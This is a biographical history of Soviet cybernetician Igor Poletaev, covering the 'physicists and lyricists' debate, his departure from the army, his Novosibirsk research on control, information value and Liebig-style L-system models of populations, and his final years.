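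The paper printed the half-page on 11 October, and two days later Boris Slutsky's poem "Physicists and Lyricists" gave the argument its name. Poletaev later misremembered Ehrenburg's article as also appearing in October. Readers wrote in for months, and Poletaev complained that the editors printed only letters supporting Ehrenburg. One side's slogan was that people would need a branch of lilac even in space, though it is uncertain who wrote it first. Poletaev labelled his folder on the affair "Geranium in Space".

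Poletaev estimated that four in ten colleagues at his institute agreed with him, and he considered them the capable ones. Near the end of his life he wrote that he had been defending freedom of choice, meaning that adults may choose their occupation and no poet should call an engineer inferior for his. This is a better argument than the one he published, which dismissed Bach and Blok and so judged other people's tastes much as Ehrenburg had judged Yuri's. Unlike Yuri, Poletaev painted, played several instruments and owned a huge collection of classical recordings.

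### Leaving the army

Poletaev also exercised freedom of choice in politics by not joining the Communist Party. When officials invited him to join, he replied gravely that he was not ready, because he was not yet convinced that the electromagnetic field was material. Lenin had made it party doctrine that the world was material, so the recruiters usually gave up. Because Poletaev was not a member, he could not be expelled from the party for supporting Kitov.

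Andrei wrote that after the network proposal was rejected, the army's political officers began a campaign against "technocrats" in the ranks. Most of the reform-minded colonels had joined up in the summer of 1941, so they reached twenty years of service in the summer of 1961, and many soon left. His father, who qualified for a military pension that year, also left.

The other two officers stayed longer. The party readmitted Kitov in 1961, and he remained an officer until June 1967. Buslenko later ran the computing centre for two years before leaving the army, and Isaev says he did not leave quietly. Andrei also claimed that the army began building automated control systems only after a fifteen-year delay. That overstates the delay, at least for air defence. After his dismissal, Kitov moved to another military institute, where he led the development of software for automated air-defence control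 in the early 1960s. The generals had rejected a network shared with civilians, but they still wanted their own computers.

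## Research at the Novosibirsk Institute of Mathematics, 1961–1983

In the autumn of 1961 Poletaev moved to Akademgorodok, a research town near Novosibirsk with institutes of the Academy of Sciences' Siberian Branch. Andrei Poletaev wrote that Sergei Sobolev, the director of the Institute of Mathematics, gave his father a job there. Vadim Ratner, a biologist who met Poletaev soon after the move, thought that Aleksei Lyapunov had invited him. Both may be right, since Lyapunov was moving to the same institute and could have suggested Poletaev to Sobolev. Ratner also called Poletaev a former student of Lyapunov's at the Artillery Academy, but this is less convincing because Andrei's detailed account of his father's education does not mention it.

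Ratner first saw Poletaev at Lyapunov's house. It was raining hard, and Ratner had taken off his sandals to keep them dry. A thin, greying man with a sharp gaze opened the door, looked in surprise at his wet heels and said nothing.

Poletaev soon set the tone of discussions at the Coffee-Cybernetics Club, where young scientists met every week to argue about anything they liked. Ratner believed he was the club's president, whose only right was to abstain in any vote. Poletaev spoke fast, objected instantly and liked to tell people that his opinion was perpendicular to theirs.

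At the institute he ran a laboratory that worked on pattern recognition, economies, ecosystems, physiology and population genetics. In 1970 he published a collection of its papers, "Studies in Cybernetics", edited by Lyapunov. Ratner mentions Poletaev's students without naming them. G. A. Nudel'man took up Poletaev's methods and used his term "L-system" in the title of a 1971 paper, *Синтез L-система с двумя лимитирующими компонентами* ("Synthesis of an L-System with Two Limiting Components").

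### Miassovo

Much of this work concerned living things, an interest that Andrei traced to the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky. After the war Timofeev-Resovsky had spent several years in a closed atomic research centre in the Urals, and many people thought he had disappeared. In about 1956 Lyapunov was walking in the Ilmen nature reserve when he came across him working at a biological station on Lake Bolshoe Miassovo. Lyapunov later introduced him to Poletaev in Moscow, and Poletaev took his children to the station in the summer of 1959.

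Timofeev-Resovsky ran seminars there without regard to rank, which he said he had learned from Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. In hot weather the speaker and the audience stood in the lake. The ecologist Argenta Titlyanova remembered one talk on the moons of Mars and another by a visiting expert on cheese-making. But Timofeev-Resovsky insisted on exact definitions, and he sobered many physicists and chemists who had come to explain biology.

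Poletaev gave a talk on the concepts of cybernetics and their use in biology. He startled the audience by predicting that computers would soon be the size of a cigarette packet, and few believed him. About two weeks later, several of the scientists wrote a science-fiction story about a "convariantly reduplicating universal robot". They borrowed the phrase from Timofeev-Resovsky, who used "convariant reduplication" for the way genes copy themselves along with any changes they have acquired.

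Poletaev's son Andrei thought the visit began to affect his father's research only some years later. By then Poletaev was a regular speaker at summer schools on theoretical biology. He was learning from Timofeev-Resovsky and Lyapunov, who played the decisive part in establishing the mathematical study of populations in the 1960s, according to Poluektov's *Mathematical models in the theory of biological populations and communities* (2012).

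### What counts as control

Poletaev shared Timofeev-Resovsky's concern for definitions, which led him into a long disagreement with Lyapunov. According to Ratner, Lyapunov's account of control systems was so broad that even a stone on the road would fit it. Poletaev wanted a narrower one. He argued that in an act of control a weak signal has much larger physical effects, and that describing this in terms of information explains more than describing it in terms of matter and energy.

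Poletaev cited Timofeev-Resovsky's "amplifier principle" in biology. A mutation may alter only a few atoms in a fertilised egg, but the embryo copies the change into every cell, and the adult may have eyes of a different colour. A biologist can explain the colour by the gene's role in controlling development, not by the energy in those atoms.

Poletaev's definition of control requires more than a small cause with a large effect. It also requires that a description in terms of information be more useful than a physical one. Only this second requirement excludes an avalanche. A falling stone can release thousands of tonnes of snow, but the weight of the snow and the angle of the slope explain the avalanche, and an engineer learns nothing useful by calling the stone a signal. Under this definition, control depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain, which Lyapunov could reasonably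 have disliked.

Ratner's example of the stone also exaggerates Lyapunov's position. In *О методологических вопросах математической биологии* ("On Methodological Questions of Mathematical Biology"), Lyapunov and Bagrinovskaya (1975) identified control in living nature with the coding, transmission, processing and storage of information, and with the influence of information on life processes. They divided biological models into those with control and those without, so Lyapunov did not find control everywhere. But he did not require a signal to have effects larger than itself. Neither Lyapunov nor Poletaev changed his mind, and Ratner taught both views to his students as complementary.

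Poletaev also complained that the growth of cybernetics had done little to clarify the term "information", and he warned against confusing the entropy of a source of messages with the physical entropy of an object. A six-gram copper coin, for example, has a physical entropy equivalent to about 3 × 10²³ bits, while the result of tossing it carries one bit.

Poletaev also used the terms "value of information" and "competence". In 1961 he had proposed studying the value of information for defence and the economy. This value does not depend only on the number of bits. If frost comes on one night in ten, a perfect frost forecast carries about 0.47 bits by Shannon's formula. The forecast carries the same number of bits after a gardener has harvested his plants, but it is then worth nothing to him.

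In a 1996 lecture on Poletaev, Albert Molchanov said that these terms were meant to make people study control together with the system under control. He did not define "competence", but given this purpose, it probably refers to a system's ability to use a signal. A thermometer that distinguishes eight temperatures can supply up to three bits, but a heater that is either on or off can use only one. Molchanov thought these ideas important and regretted that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed them properly.

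### From stocks to flows

At the end of the 1960s Poletaev told Andrei that people had talked enough about the unity of all control systems and that it was time to build particular models. He based his own on a rule, popularised by the chemist Justus Liebig in 1840, that the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a plant's needs limits the plant's growth.

Suppose that a tonne of wheat needs 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus, and that a field contains 60 kg of nitrogen and 20 kg of phosphorus. The nitrogen is enough for 3 tonnes and the phosphorus for 5, so the harvest is

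min(60/20, 20/4) = 3 tonnes

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. More phosphorus would make no difference. Another 40 kg of nitrogen would raise the harvest to 5 tonnes, and any nitrogen beyond that would be useless, because phosphorus would have become the limiting factor.

Poletaev extended Liebig's rule from stocks to flows and to the capacity of the parts that handle them. If the roots in the same field can absorb only 0.5 kg of nitrogen a day, they take up 50 kg in a season of 100 days, and the harvest is 2.5 tonnes although the soil has enough nitrogen for 3. A factory with plenty of steel but too few presses is limited in the same way. Andrei wrote that the idea came from his father's work on the economic models of Wassily Leontief, in which each industry combines its inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one limits the whole output. Poletaev saw that the same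 equations could describe a factory and an organism. He called anything that worked this way an L-system, after Liebig.

Molchanov gave Poletaev too much credit when he called this the decisive step that turned Liebig's term into a real scientific concept, and compared it with William Hamilton's treatment of position and momentum on equal terms in mechanics. The British botanist Frederick Blackman had already argued in 1905 that the slowest factor sets the rate of a process such as photosynthesis. Poletaev's contribution was to put such limits into equations for how a system changes over time, and to let the limiting factor change as the system develops.

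### Time and food

Poletaev published his first paper on the subject in 1966, in Lyapunov's series *Problems of Cybernetics*. One of its simplest models appears in *Дифференциальные уравнения динамики биологических сообществ* ("Differential Equations of the Dynamics of Biological Communities", 1976) by Yu. I. Gil'derman, a mathematician at the same institute. In this model, a single population lives on one kind of food. Each animal divides its activity among maintaining its body, feeding and breeding. Its total activity is limited, and it cannot spend more energy than its food provides.

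At each step the modeller uses the current amount of food to work out the best division of activity, for example the one that allows the most breeding. This division determines how many animals are born and how much food they eat, which sets the starting point for the next step. If the aim and the limits are linear, each step is a linear programming problem, the method Poletaev had used for air defence.

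For example, suppose an animal is active for 12 hours a day and needs 12 units of energy to stay alive, and each hour of breeding uses another 4. If it gains 4 units per hour of feeding, it does best to feed for 7.5 hours and breed for 4.5. If food is scarcer and it gains only 2 units per hour, it has to feed for 10 hours and can breed for only 2. In both cases, it could breed more if it had either more time or richer food. An animal that divides its day optimally therefore has two limiting factors at once, which is a problem for a theory that assumes only one.

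### Predators and prey

In 1973 Poletaev applied the method to the best-known model in ecology, the predator-prey model of the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. Volterra had assumed that the number of prey caught is proportional to the number of encounters, and so to the product of the two populations. Under this assumption, if prey become a thousand times more common, each predator eats a thousand times as much. Alekseev (1976), in *Biophysics of communities of living organisms*, credits V. S. Ivlev, who studied how fish feed, with being the first to give this fault serious attention, in the 1940s.

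Poletaev's equations, as Gil'derman gives them, limit the catch. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, the two populations change at the rates

x′ = a₁ min(x, E) − a₂x − a₃ min(y, λxy, F)

y′ = b₁ min(y, λxy, F) − b₂y

The terms with a₂ and b₂ represent natural deaths. Prey births depend either on the number of prey or on an outside limit E, such as available food or space. Both equations share a term for the catch. When prey are scarce, the number of encounters limits the catch, as in Volterra's model. When prey are plentiful, the number of predators limits it, because each can eat only so much, and an outside limit F may cap the total.

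As an example with invented figures, let a₁ = 2, a₂ = a₃ = b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.5, λ = 0.01, E = 300 and F = 150. With 100 predators and 50 prey, encounters limit the catch to 50 per unit of time. With 200 prey, the number of predators limits it to 100. The limiting factor changes at 100 prey.

If the populations start at 60 prey and 100 predators, they go round in Volterra's cycles for ever, the prey between about 41 and 60 and the predators between about 87 and 114. But if they start at 500 prey and 400 predators, both outside limits apply and the equations become

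x′ = 450 − x and y′ = 150 − 0.5y

The prey then settle at 450 and the predators at 300. The same two species can oscillate or live in a steady balance, depending on their starting numbers, and a large enough disturbance could move them from one pattern to the other. Volterra's equations allow only the cycles. Gil'derman found this result by analysing the equations and did not compare it with real animals.

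The switches divide the possible combinations of x and y into five regions. In four of them the equations are linear, so a mathematician can solve them exactly and join the solutions at the boundaries. The catch does not jump at a switch, so the populations' paths have no corners there. In the fifth region, where encounters limit the catch, Poletaev kept Volterra's nonlinear equations unchanged, so Molchanov's statement that all the nonlinearity in such models lies on the boundaries is not quite true of this one.

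Poletaev was also not the first to use different equations in different regions. Vladimir Kostitsyn did so in 1937 for partnerships between species, though Gil'derman thought Kostitsyn expressed the principle less clearly, and his paths did have corners.

Andrei mentions a model of plant growth among his father's other examples. Lyapunov used the same device in a 1968 model of photosynthesis in the ocean, in which growth depends on whichever is scarcer, light or carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide can limit growth near the surface, while light becomes the limit further down. Gil'derman pointed out that the graph of a minimum has a corner where one limit takes over from another, whereas the usual proofs that such equations have a solution require smooth functions.

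### How far the method reached

L-systems had a modest place in Soviet mathematical biology by the mid-1970s. Alekseev included one approving sentence about Poletaev's predator-prey studies in a long review. Lyapunov and Bagrinovskaya used models with limiting factors as their example of models whose form changes as they run.

Poletaev hoped that the method would simplify large systems, since at any moment the modeller needs only the equations for the factors that matter. Identifying those factors is difficult, because ten processes with three possible limits each may have as many as 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Gil'derman warned that population equations in general became impractical for the dozens or hundreds of species in a natural community. Molchanov, who admired the method, thought that the boundaries could be extremely intricate in systems with many parts. He saw a likely connection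 with the theory of bifurcations, which are sudden changes in behaviour caused by small changes in conditions, but said that nobody had worked it out.

Ratner made the most ambitious use of the idea. His colleague R. N. Churaev built models in which genes switch on and off at thresholds, and applied them to the development of a virus, phage lambda, inside a bacterial cell. Ratner later applied the idea to evolution. For example, if a cell makes a substance with three enzymes in succession, which can process 100, 40 and 70 molecules a second, it produces 40 a second. A mutation that speeds up the first enzyme doesn't change the output, so natural selection does not act on it. A mutation that raises the second enzyme's rate to 80 increases the output to 70, and the third enzyme becomes the limit.

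Ratner concluded that most genes spend long periods free from selection. This supported Motoo Kimura's view that most molecular evolution is neutral. It also offered an answer to a problem J. B. S. Haldane had raised in the 1950s. If selection acted separately on 50 genes and removed a tenth of the offspring each time, only about one in 200 would survive. Ratner and S. N. Rodin proposed that selection works as a relay, acting on a few limiting genes and then moving on to others. The argument depends on a sharp bottleneck, but in 1973 the biochemists Henrik Kacser and James Burns showed that several enzymes usually share control of the flow.

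Ratner also wrote in 1998 that biophysicists in Krasnoyarsk were still using Poletaev's approach. The city's university lists *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (2011) among its publications, which shows there was interest in the subject. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* traces the law to Liebig, however, so Ratner is the only source for Poletaev's influence there.

Research of this kind has also exposed a weakness in Liebig's rule. *Correlations, Risk and Crisis* (2009) proves that if an organism obeys the rule and uses its resources in the best way, adaptation evens out the pressures on it. For example, an animal that faces a cold stress of 10 and a hunger stress of 4, and has 8 units of protection to divide between them, does best to spend 7 on the cold and 1 on the hunger. This leaves 3 of each and no single limiting factor. The animal that divided its day between feeding and breeding was in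 much the same position.

*Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021) also cites field measurements of young trees which suggest that light and other resources can limit growth at the same time. But when several pressures make one another much worse, adaptation tends to have the opposite effect, leaving fewer of them that matter. L-systems are therefore most useful for organisms or economies that have not had time to adjust to their shortages.

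### The last years

In the 1970s the early freedom of Akademgorodok faded. Ratner recalled that Poletaev had many enemies there, and that things got worse after Lyapunov died in 1973. The laboratory came under constant administrative and ideological pressure, and some of its staff emigrated. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wrote one or two letters supporting Poletaev, but they had no effect. Ratner does not say who applied the pressure or what they objected to. Poletaev's bluntness and refusal to join the party probably made his position harder, but the Higher Party School in Novosibirsk repeatedly invited him to lecture. He criticised the Soviet economy there, and Ratner thought he went unpunished because he was entertaining and the audience was closed.

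Poletaev was often ill in these years but went on working. He wrote a caustic essay on "foolology", the science of fools. Ratner had no copy but hoped that someone would publish it. Andrei says that by the late 1970s Poletaev had come up with the joke that cybernetics, once called a reactionary pseudoscience, was not reactionary, not pseudo and not a science, and that Molchanov later made the same joke independently.

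Poletaev never retired. He died suddenly on 20 July 1983, at 68. The day before, a doctor had diagnosed intercostal neuralgia, a nerve pain in the chest. His son Andrei calls the diagnosis "remarkable", apparently ironically, but does not give the real cause of death. In a short will, Poletaev asked his friends not to be gloomy at the wake, because being cheerful would be more pleasant for everyone. According to Ratner, he also forbade an official funeral with bands and speeches. His gravestone in Akademgorodok reads "Engineer I. A. Poletaev".
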